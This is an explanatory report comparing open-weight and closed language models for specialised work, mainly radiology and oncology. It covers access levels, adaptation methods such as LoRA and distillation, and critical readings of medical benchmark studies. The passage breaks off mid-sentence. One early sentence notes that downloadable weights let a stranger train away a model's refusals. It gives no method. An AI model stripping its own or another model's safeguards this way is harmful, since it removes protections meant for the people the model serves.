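# Open-weight and closed AI models in specialised fields: performance, reproducibility, auditing, misuse and control

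## Open-weight models, closed models and how a model is adapted to a field

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the code that runs them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Both kinds can answer questions about medicine, chemistry or structural engineering without being adapted to those fields. An organisation that wants a model for technical work usually still has to adapt it, and the choice between an open-weight and a closed model limits how it can do so.

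A hospital radiology department might want a model that turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a report in the house format, or one that searches old reports for patients with a lung nodule who never came back for a second scan. The department can rent a closed model and pay by the amount of text, or it can download an open-weight one, probably somewhat weaker, and run it on a machine in the hospital.

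The choice between an open-weight and a closed model affects five things. The first is accuracy, or how often the model misses a nodule or reports one that isn't there. Repeatability matters because a department that tested a model in March needs the same report to give the same answer in November. Inspection means examining the model's internal workings or training data when somebody has to explain a wrong answer. Misuse mostly affects people outside the department, since the files that let a hospital retrain a model also let a stranger train away its refusals. Control concerns who can alter the model, raise its price or withdraw it.

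### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" cover at least four different arrangements.

| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the user can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The answer | The wording of the request | The text of past answers |
| API (a program sends text to the hosted model and receives its output) | The answer and usually a version name | Instructions, some settings, sometimes the weights through the provider's own tuning service | Past answers and training examples, but not the model |
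| Downloadable weights | Every weight, every internal value, the probability of each possible next word | Anything, within the licence | A complete working copy |
| Fully open model | All of that, plus the training data and training code | The original training too, given enough computing power | A copy and the means to rebuild it |

A chat product contains more than a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists other components it may have, including filters, web search, stored facts about the user, and hidden instructions that the provider puts before every request. If the answers improve one week, a radiology department using the product cannot tell whether the model or another component changed.

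An API removes some of that uncertainty. The department can often request a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model, and send it thousands of reports under the same settings. Even then, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the large providers do not offer fully deterministic output. Snapshots also expire. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but previews can be retired with about two weeks' notice. The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, so a hospital that spent the first six months validating it would have about ten months to use it.

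Downloaded weights can be used indefinitely, and anyone who runs them can read the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible outputs. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence, which a doctor would want to know for a diagnosis, start from these probabilities. The user of a chat product can only ask the model how confident it is, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that the figure it gives has no guaranteed relation to the probability it computed. They also caution that a developer can replace or remove the files, so a careful user stores a copy and notes the download date, and that results can still vary with the hardware and software that run the model.

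Many users also rent open-weight models from third-party hosts, and they can see roughly as much of the model as an API user can. The host also decides how long the model stays available. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) withdrew Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from two US regions in July 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A customer who depended on that model could move to another host or run it on their own machines. When OpenAI retires a snapshot, the customer has neither option without a private arrangement with OpenAI.

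Fully open models are rarer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with a full data recipe. If a radiology department, for example, tests a model on reports that were already in the model's training data, a high score means little, and only someone with the data can check directly for this overlap.

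### What researchers do with weights

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed papers to estimate how much people use this extra access. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024). For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, which gave 557 papers, including 41 duplicates. They found that 258 of these papers (242 without duplicates) described work that nobody could have done through a closed model's API or website. For comparison, they also reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, nearly all on GPT-4 and Claude 3.

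They sorted what they found into eight kinds of use. Many papers fit more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a small set of task examples | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Study of the weights and internal values | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Shrinking a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | Yes |
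| Modification | Other changes to the model, such as a longer input limit | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Further training on a large body of plain text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Joining models, or parts of models | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Timing and testing models on different machines | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Text in, text out | Not counted | No |

In one radiology paper that combines existing models, researchers at Cairo University joined an image-recognition model already trained on chest X-rays to a language model. The first model reads the X-ray and the second writes the report. The new system is built from parts of both models, which is impossible if either is available only through an API.

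All 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3 did so by prompting. Miller and colleagues searched separately for fine-tuning of closed models and found eight papers, all on OpenAI's GPT-3 line. Prompting is enough to measure accuracy, test for bias, label data or generate training examples, but it can be frustrating. One group that tested GPT-4's mathematics before it had API access could not find out which version it was testing or adjust the randomness of the answers.

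Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so their percentages describe what researchers do when they need the weights, not what share of research needs them. Most of the papers come from computer science, where studying the internals of models is part of the work, whereas a radiology department might need only prompting for years. The sample also ends in 2024, and most of its models have between 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

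The "needs weights" column also depends on what closed providers sell. Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their point of comparison. In June 2025 it accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data, half its limit earlier in their project, and let customers choose among three training methods and adjust three numerical settings. Amazon already offered more than this. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) describes continued pretraining on Nova, Amazon's own closed models, so at least one "yes" in that column has an exception.

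### Ways to adapt a model

Adaptation is any change that fits a general model to a field, whether or not it touches the weights.

Prompting is the cheapest way to adapt a model. The department describes the task and the report format, and includes a few finished reports as examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the department has to send and pay for the instructions and examples with every request. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's closed Gemini models, tells customers to start with prompting and to train a model only if errors keep recurring.

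Retrieval adds documents to the prompt. Someone splits the department's protocols, guidelines and past reports into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a request comes in, a search program finds the passages that match it best, and the software adds them to the prompt with the question. The model answers using both. A new guideline takes effect as soon as it enters the index, without any training. Miller and colleagues class retrieval as a form of prompting, which seems right, since it changes nothing inside the model and works equally well with a closed one. But with a closed model, the retrieved passages go to the provider, including patient details unless the hospital removes them first.

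Continued pretraining changes a model's weights by repeating the procedure of its original training on a large body of text from one field. The training program runs through the text and, at each point, adjusts the weights to make the word that comes next slightly more probable. Nobody has to write questions or answers for it. One group in the CSET sample used it to train Meta's Llama 2 further on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. Continued pretraining typically updates all or most of the weights and takes more text and computing power than many researchers have, which may be why so few of the papers tried it.

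Fine-tuning works from fewer examples, which someone has prepared with more care. It comes in several forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, say dictated findings and the finished report, and makes the correct output more probable. Google Cloud gives hundreds to thousands of pairs as typical.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with a mark for the better one. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.
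- Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no model answers. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, a scoring program rates them (from −1 to 1 in Google's service), and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A few dozen to a few hundred prompts can be enough.

For the radiology department, such a scoring program could check that a draft report contains every measurement in the dictation and never swaps left and right. Supervised pairs are better for habits that are hard to describe. Google Cloud mentions summaries that must replace each speaker's name with a numbered placeholder, which is similar to how a hospital removes patients' names.

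Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the cost in memory and computing is considerable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets around most of it. A language model holds the bulk of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, made of two thin matrices B and A:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W' is the matrix that the adapted model uses. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The user chooses the rank r, which is a small whole number, and the constant α, which scales the correction. B normally starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model.

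Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16. Full fine-tuning would train 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA trains 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in each of B and A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count.

This saving restricts the form of the correction, because each of the 4,096 columns of BA must be a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. The difference in quality depends on the task. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, highlights BTL-3, a rank-32 LoRA correction for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B that is meant for coding agents, and takes its strong benchmark results as a sign that LoRA is still useful. At rank 32, the correction to the matrix above would need 262,144 trained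 numbers, still under 2% of the number in the full matrix.

The trained B and A matrices form an adapter, a file far smaller than the model. The department could keep one adapter for chest X-rays and another for brain scans, and load either onto the same base model. But an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights and is useless without them, which is a problem for anyone whose base model belongs to someone else.

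Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The department could have a strong model draft several thousand reports, have its radiologists remove the bad ones, and fine-tune a small model on the rest. The small model might then run on a single machine in the hospital. This version needs only the teacher's text. Another version also uses the teacher's internal values, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, which requires access to the teacher's weights. Developers of closed models have reason to dislike distillation by outsiders, since it copies what they sell. The news site ForkLog (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes requests about model distillation to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

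### What closed providers let customers train

Prompting and retrieval work with any closed model that accepts enough text. Training one depends on whether its provider allows it, and some providers have expanded that access while others have reduced it.

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning. It stopped taking new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Anthropic's models were never widely available for tuning on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, in a single US region. AWS withdrew that model from the region on 10 September, which appears to leave Bedrock customers with no Claude model to tune.

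Google, by contrast, offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning for Gemini. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only two models for reinforcement tuning, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from Google's lighter and faster lines. Customers use the tuned model through a Google endpoint and pay 1.5 times the base model's price for each request. Amazon's list of methods for Nova is the longest of the four and includes distillation, full-model training and the continued pretraining that CSET's yardstick lacked.

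A radiology department can train a closed model, though often not the provider's best one. With Google's and Amazon's services, the department supplies the training examples and runs the resulting model on the provider's platform. If it trained an open-weight model on its own premises instead, it would own a file that still worked after the developer stopped supporting the base model.

### Where the two kinds stand in December 2026

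The strongest commercial models, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are closed. The leading open-weight models trail them by about four months, according to one estimate that Mozilla quotes. Most of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Meta, Google and Nvidia in the United States and Mistral in France also publish weights.

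Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how closely open-weight and closed models now compete. When Moonshot announced it in October 2026, the model scored above Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot promised to release the weights on 4 November.

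Few hospitals, however, could run the open-weight model near the top of the rankings themselves. It has 3 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 3 terabytes of memory and require a rack of specialised processors. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model that BTL-3 corrects would need about 27 gigabytes at the same rate, which fits on one good graphics processor. The model that a radiology department can keep in its own building is therefore about a hundred times smaller, and a test result for the larger model is weak evidence of how the smaller one performs.

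## Side-by-side tests on professional tasks

Several medical research groups have given closed and open-weight models the same questions, without training either kind further, and marked the answers against one key. The best closed model usually scored higher, by 5 to 35 percentage points. However, some of the published gaps change once one checks which models the researchers included, when they tested them and how they calculated the difference.

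### Treatment decisions in cancer care

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is among the better controlled of these tests, because it ran nine recent models under the same settings. This oncology study assembled 2,005 questions, including 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Each of these 1,586 describes a patient at one point in a guideline's decision tree, and the model has to name the next step. Sometimes the right step is to ask for more information. For example, if nobody has tested a patient's colorectal tumour for changes in the RAS and BRAF genes, that test has to come before certain drugs.

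The other 419 questions come from published case reports of patients with colorectal cancer. The model has to name a treatment, and the answer counted as correct is the treatment the patient's doctors gave. That treatment isn't always what a guideline would recommend, since journals prefer unusual cases.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues sent all the questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers. They gave every model the same instructions and set randomness to zero. They mention no repeat runs. A fixed program marked the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with it in 228 of 245 judgements.

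| Model | Access, as labelled in the study | Guideline questions (share correct) | Case questions (overlap with drugs given, 0 to 1) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.372 | 0.280 | $20.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 0.325 | 0.338 | $3.73 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 0.322 | 0.207 | $2.07 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Open-weight | 0.318 | 0.273 | $2.26 |
| Minimax M2.7 | Open-weight | 0.315 | 0.234 | $3.17 |
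| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.302 | 0.250 | $38.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 0.277 | 0.206 | $10.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.230 | 0.198 | $9.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 0.158 | 0.197 | $16.03 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came top on the guideline questions, ahead of GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Zhang and colleagues call the difference a 14.5% accuracy gap, which a hurried reader could take to mean 14.5 more correct answers in every hundred. The same two scores give several different figures:

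- The absolute gap is 0.372 − 0.325 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.
- As a share of the open-weight model's score, the gap is 0.047 / 0.325 = 14.5%.
- As a share of the closed model's score, it is 0.047 / 0.372 = 12.6%.
- As a share of the open-weight model's errors, it is 0.047 / 0.675 = 7.0%.

All of these figures describe the same 75 or so questions out of 1,586. The absolute gap is the most useful to a hospital because it converts into a number of cases. In a hundred decisions like these, Claude would get about five more right than GLM-5.1, but would still get about 63 wrong.

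Claude's 75 extra correct answers are spread unevenly across the question types. On the 920 questions where a guideline allows several treatments, Claude led GLM-5.1 by only 1.9 points (49.7% against 47.8%). On the 246 questions that depend on finding the right pathway, Claude got between 13% and 17% right and GLM-5.1 between 2% and 3%. These pathway questions account for about 31 of the 75, and questions with missing information account for another 28. A clinic whose patients rarely move from one pathway to another might see little difference between the two models.

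Comparing only the best model of each kind also leaves out most of the models tested. By the study's own labels, the five open-weight models average 0.311 on the guideline questions and the four closed ones 0.266. The open-weight group is therefore 4.6 points ahead on average, although its best model is 4.7 points behind the best closed one. Both gaps depend on which models the researchers included, so neither is strong evidence that one kind is better. The study did not test two more capable Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which customers could already rent in May, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

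The scoring also favours caution. Zhang and colleagues count asking for more information before acting as the right response to 1,337 of the 1,586 guideline questions. These include the 920 questions that they describe elsewhere as choices between permitted treatments, so it is unclear what a low score on those 920 means. A model that tends to act without asking will lose many marks, whatever it knows about cancer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, against 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Those seven include two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so caution looks more like a trait of individual models than, as Zhang and colleagues treat it, a trait of open-weight ones.

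The open-weight models look best on cost. Claude cost 5.5 times as much to run as GLM-5.1, and GPT-5.5 cost ten times as much while scoring lower. But the difference between Claude and GLM-5.1 was only $16.95 for 2,005 questions, or less than one cent each. A hospital that pays an oncologist to check every answer would probably not choose a model for that saving, although a company processing millions of records might. These are rental prices, and a hospital that ran GLM-5.1 itself would pay for processors, electricity and staff.

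Claude was the most accurate of the nine models, but it also had the highest rate of one kind of dangerous error. In 6.0% of the case questions (about 25), it recommended at least one drug that the answer key ruled out for that patient. This rate isn't an estimate of how often Claude would harm patients, because the key reflects one team's decisions in unusual cases. But a hospital that compared the models only on accuracy would miss these errors.

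The two kinds of model also get different questions right. Claude answered 34.2% of all 2,005 questions correctly, and the open-weight Minimax M2.7 correctly answered a further 11% that Claude missed, for a combined 45.3%. That gain is more than twice the gap between Claude and GLM-5.1 on the guideline questions, but to benefit from it, a user would have to know which model's answer to trust. For 42% of the questions, none of the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave a correct answer.

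### Choosing a scan

The gap was much wider in a radiology test. When a doctor requests a scan, the radiology department has to decide whether to use CT or MRI, which part of the body to scan, which contrast phases to use and how soon to do it. *Influence of structured output constraints* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 request forms that a radiologist had modelled on real ones, including their odd abbreviations and typing errors. Each model answered once in free text and once in a fixed format with predefined options. The table gives the share of forms on which each model got all four decisions right.

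| Model | Access | Free answers | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | Closed | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Open-weight | 41% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 40% | 41% |
| medgemma-27b-it | Open-weight | 31% | 34% |

With the fixed format, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model narrowed from 35 points to 25 because GPT-5-Thinking lost 23 points. The open-weight scores barely moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 13 points, and its lead over the best open-weight model grew from 12 points to 25. A department that used the better format for each model would again get 76% from the best closed model and 41% from the best open-weight one.

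Much of that difference comes from deciding how urgent the scan is. In its free answers, gpt-oss-120b chose the right scan type on 95% of forms, the right body region on 97%, the right contrast on 86% and the right urgency on only 51%. Multiplying the four rates gives 40%, which is its overall score. GPT-5-Thinking's rates were 100%, 100%, 95% and 80%, which multiply to 76%. Without urgency, GPT-5-Thinking would score roughly 95% and gpt-oss-120b roughly 79%, if their errors are independent. Urgency was also marked most strictly, because the two radiologists who wrote the key could accept a reasonable alternative on the other three decisions but counted any mismatch on urgency as wrong. If a department's own staff decide how soon to scan, the relevant gap is closer to 16 points than 35.

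The conditions were not quite equal either. Bahaaeldin and colleagues used the closed models through their chat websites, which include hidden instructions, but ran the open-weight models themselves on a machine with eight large processors. For the fixed format, they added software that blocked the open-weight models from producing anything outside that format, while the closed models were only instructed to follow it. This difference could have contributed to GPT-5-Thinking's fall, but the study's design offers no way to check.

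### Finding errors in reports

In one direct comparison, both kinds of model did badly at checking finished reports for mistakes. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four copies of each of 256 radiology reports and put one deliberate error in each copy. Some copies put a lesion on the wrong side of the brain. Others described something physically impossible, such as metal calcifications, contradicted their own findings, or recommended an urgent scan for a healthy patient. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B each checked all 1,024 copies once, with the randomness setting at zero.

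GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of the copies and Llama in 54.0%. The models also had to name the kind of error, and GPT-4.1 got both parts right in 48.2% of cases, against 36.0% for Llama. GPT-4.1 led by about 12 points on both measures, but the models were almost level on contradictions in CT reports (67.3% and 66.3%), and Llama was ahead on contradictions in X-ray reports, by 23 copies to 20 out of 48.

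Relative gaps between models can mislead when scores are low. GPT-4.1 found and correctly classified impossible findings in nine of 104 MRI reports (8.7%), and Llama did so in two (1.9%). The closed model's score was more than four times as high, but both scores are too low for a radiology department to want either model as a safety check.

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues tested the models only on reports that contained an error, so a program that always answered "error" would have scored 100% on detection. The test therefore doesn't measure how often either model would raise a false alarm, and radiologists would soon ignore a checker that flagged half of all correct reports. The scores that also required naming the type of error are probably the better guide, because they give less credit for indiscriminate flagging.

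### A very large test without closed models

Small samples are a weakness of the radiology studies. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. It tested 172 open-weight models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion weights, on 326,100 multiple-choice questions. The questions form 93 sets, mostly from Chinese medical examinations at four levels of seniority. All the models saw the same five worked examples, ran on the same type of processor, and had the same limit on answer length.

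Bi and colleagues ran no closed models. They compared open-weight results with closed-model scores from older papers, and concluded that the best open-weight models can match or exceed closed ones on standard medical examinations. On US licensing questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.5%, compared with 86.5% for Google's closed Med-PaLM 2. On the Chinese licensing examinations, DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 81.5%, compared with the 61.6% another group had reported for GPT-4. Both closed models are several generations old and were tested with different prompts and different selections of questions, so these comparisons don't measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026.

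The project is more useful to someone who has already decided to download a model and is choosing which one. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest average, 81.8%, and beat a version almost ten times its size, DeepSeek-R1-671B, at 76.0%. Phi4-Reasoning-14B, which is small enough to run on a single processor, reached 73.1%. Scores depended heavily on language. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0% on the US licensing questions but 52.0% on the Chinese examinations. Only 453 of the 326,100 questions are in English, so the overall ranking is a weak guide for hospitals that work in English.

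Two features of the design could distort even the ranking, and using more questions would not reduce either problem. First, an answer counted as wrong if it ran past the length limit before the model gave a letter. A model that reasons at length could lose marks that way, and Bi and colleagues did not record how often this happened to each model. Second, the examination questions were public, some for years, so they may have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

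### Mislabelled and outdated comparisons

Some comparisons go wrong in deciding which models count as open. In *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions from the test that German universities use to select medical students. The test measures reasoning with text, numbers and figures, and requires no medical knowledge. Seven models answered 144 questions five times each in October 2025, through their public websites. The open-source models averaged 65.9% and the proprietary ones 63.8%, and the paper describes the open-source models as competitive.

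That open-source average combines two systems, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Mistral Medium 3.1, neither of which has open weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. Stelling and colleagues say that Mistral Medium 3.1 is formally proprietary, and that they put it in the open group because Mistral has often released open models and they wanted the groups to balance. DeepSeek V3, the only model in the study with downloadable weights, couldn't interpret the figures, so it answered only the 72 text questions and isn't in the combined average.

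With the labels corrected, the result points the opposite way from the paper's claim. DeepSeek V3, the only open-weight model, scored 68.6% on the text questions, the lowest of the eight models, while the seven closed models averaged 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 77.8%, and its lead over DeepSeek V3 was the only difference between any two models that remained statistically significant after the study's correction for multiple comparisons. One open-weight model and 72 questions are weak evidence for any general claim.

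The oncology study has a milder case of the same problem. It labels Qwen 3.6-Plus open-weight, but Epoch AI lists that model as API access too. Moving it to the closed group cuts the open-weight models' lead in average score from 4.6 points to 3.4. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one stays at 4.7 points, since GLM-5.1 is the top open-weight model either way. Open-weight and closed models are easy to confuse because companies like Alibaba release some models and keep others on their servers, under names that differ by a word. A reader can check by looking for a download page for the exact version tested.

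Other comparisons are correctly labelled but use old models. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 real patients from a hospital in north-eastern Brazil, half with Chagas disease and half with visceral leishmaniasis. Both are parasitic infections that doctors can mistake for other illnesses. Each model received every case twice, once with instructions to answer as a male specialist and once as a female one, and listed the five most likely diagnoses. The specialist's gender made no statistically significant difference. In 48 attempts each, the closed ChatGPT-4o included the right disease 45 times, Mixtral 8x7B 32 times, Llama 3 70B 31 times and Meditron-70B nine times.

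The gap is large, and the patients were real, which is rare in this literature. But the tests took place in July and August 2024, and the paper appeared in May 2026. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 by then, yet they still draw conclusions about "currently available" open-weight models of 70 billion weights. The models also differed in age, as ChatGPT-4o was eleven weeks old when testing began and Meditron-70B dated from the year before. The study measured a gap between particular models in the summer of 2024, and a hospital choosing a model in December 2026 faces a different choice.

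Old results last even longer in reviews. In *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) compare open-weight and proprietary models for extracting information from medical records, and conclude that proprietary models are better at complex reasoning and at keeping to a required format. Their comparison table includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. For format, the proprietary examples are GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, and the open-weight example is a Llama with 8 billion weights. A difference between those models may come from their size as much as from whether their weights are open.

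Another fault is that two studies tested open-weight models through outside companies rather than locally. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues included Llama because privacy rules may require a hospital to keep a model on its own premises, but they ran it through Together AI, a third-party host. This did no harm because their patients' reports were anonymous, but a hospital that copied the set-up would be sending its text to an outside company, just as it would with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues also count local use among the advantages of open-weight models, but they accessed every model in their study through OpenRouter.

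The accuracy figures might still apply to a hospital's own machine, but only if the hospital ran the model the same way. Together AI served Llama 3.3 at two bytes per weight, which takes 140 gigabytes for the weights alone. That is more than one 80-gigabyte processor can hold, so a department with only one such processor would have to compress the model and test it again. Hosts can also differ in how they run the same weights. Bahaaeldin and colleagues and da Silva and colleagues ran their open-weight models locally, so their results are better evidence of what a hospital could get from its own equipment.

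### Adaptation and everyday use

None of these studies measures what a hospital would gain by adapting a model, even those that include a model with extra medical training. Meditron-70B, which had continued pretraining on medical papers and guidelines, did far worse on the Brazilian cases than the general models. This doesn't show that the medical training hurt, because Meditron is built on an older Llama than the one da Silva and colleagues compared it with, and its medical texts were mostly in English while the cases were in Portuguese. Likewise, Google's medical model medgemma-27b-it came last in the scan test, but it is less than a quarter of the size of the next smallest open-weight model there. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers have to compare a model with the same model before that training.

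This makes side-by-side scores less useful to a department that plans to adapt its model. A 35-point gap measured before fine-tuning could shrink if the department fine-tuned the open-weight model on several thousand of its own request forms, but it could stay the same if the department also gave the closed model those examples.

All of these tests are also medical, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model ranged from under 5 points to 35, depending on the task. A law firm or a chemical laboratory has no good reason to assume that any figure in that range applies to contracts or reaction conditions.

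In real use, people work with the model, and this changes the result. Bahaaeldin and colleagues came closest to testing this. A first-year radiology resident working alone got all four decisions right on 19% of the request forms, then repeated the task with GPT-5-Thinking's help and scored 65%. Some of that improvement may have come from doing the task a second time. GPT-5-Thinking scored 11 points higher by itself, so the resident must have rejected or missed correct suggestions on some forms. A third-year resident without a model scored 80%. Nobody tried the same experiment with an open-weight model, whose advice would have been wrong more often and might have made the resident trust it less.

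## Training experiments on what adaptation adds

Some researchers have tested a model before and after training, alongside a closed model that it might replace. Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024). They asked how much a laboratory, hospital or government office would lose by using a small open-weight model instead of ChatGPT, and concluded that the loss was marginal.

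### Small models on a cheap processor

Wolfe and colleagues trained three open-weight models of about 7 billion weights each, using LoRA on one rented processor that cost 32 cents an hour. One task was to decide whether the name and address on a North Carolina property deed belonged to the same person as a name and address in the voter records. Another was to judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim about the climate, refuted it or left it open. The table gives each model's best accuracy with up to three worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy after training.

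| Model | Access | Records, prompted | Records, trained (700 examples) | Climate, prompted | Climate, trained (4,298 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Closed | 97% | Not trained | 72% | Not trained |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Closed | 85% | 97% | 52% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 83% | 97% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Open-weight | 77% | 97% | 25% | 74% |
| Falcon 7B | Open-weight | 60% | 96% | 46% | 73% |

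After training, Mistral beat GPT-4-Turbo by 3 points on the climate claims, or about 46 of the 1,535 test questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model trained on the same examples, came within 2 points of Mistral. The four trained models scored between 25% and 62% before training and between 73% and 75% after it, so the examples evidently mattered much more than the choice of model. Llama's initial 25% is worse than random guessing among three answers, and its other scores are consistent with giving almost every question the same answer. Some of its 49-point gain probably came from learning to use the three labels rather than learning about climate.

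Training Mistral on the climate examples and testing it once cost $3.49, compared with $6.60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. After that, one pass through the test questions cost $0.29 with Mistral, $0.78 with the trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and $2.60 with GPT-4-Turbo. However, Mistral took 55 minutes to complete that pass, while the trained GPT-3.5-Turbo took about seven.

"Marginal" describes the results on these two tasks better than those on two others that Wolfe and colleagues ran. In spotting toxic comments, the trained Mistral reached 57% accuracy, 14 points behind the trained GPT-3.5-Turbo's 71%. Training had improved Mistral by 1 point. In answering questions about scientific papers, Mistral scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.11 higher than before training but 0.22 behind GPT-3.5-Turbo. The early claim therefore holds for sorting short texts into a few categories, and against closed models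 that are now several generations old.

### Small classifiers as a third option

Sorting texts doesn't require a model that can write. BERT and its relatives, older language models with a few hundred million weights at most, attach a label to a text or to each word in it. Their weights are free to download, and they run on ordinary computers.

Studies of such models usually report F1, because accuracy can mislead when most cases are normal. Suppose 100 reports in a large pile mention an unexpected finding, and a model flags 90 reports, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80/90 = 0.89. Its recall, the share of findings that it catches, is 80/100 = 0.80. F1 combines the two:

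F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20) = 0.84

The 10 and the 20 are the false alarms and the misses. The formula doesn't count the reports that the model correctly did not flag, so a model that never flagged anything would score zero, however many of the reports were normal.

In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used small classifiers to detect negation in radiology reports. Negation is a common problem for software that highlights words such as "fracture", because it also flags "no fracture". They had 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, in which a radiologist had marked every phrase that ruled something out. They trained three BERT-type models on 4,200 of the reports and tested them on 1,200 others. They also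 tested large models on the same 1,200 reports, giving them instructions and ten examples but no additional training.

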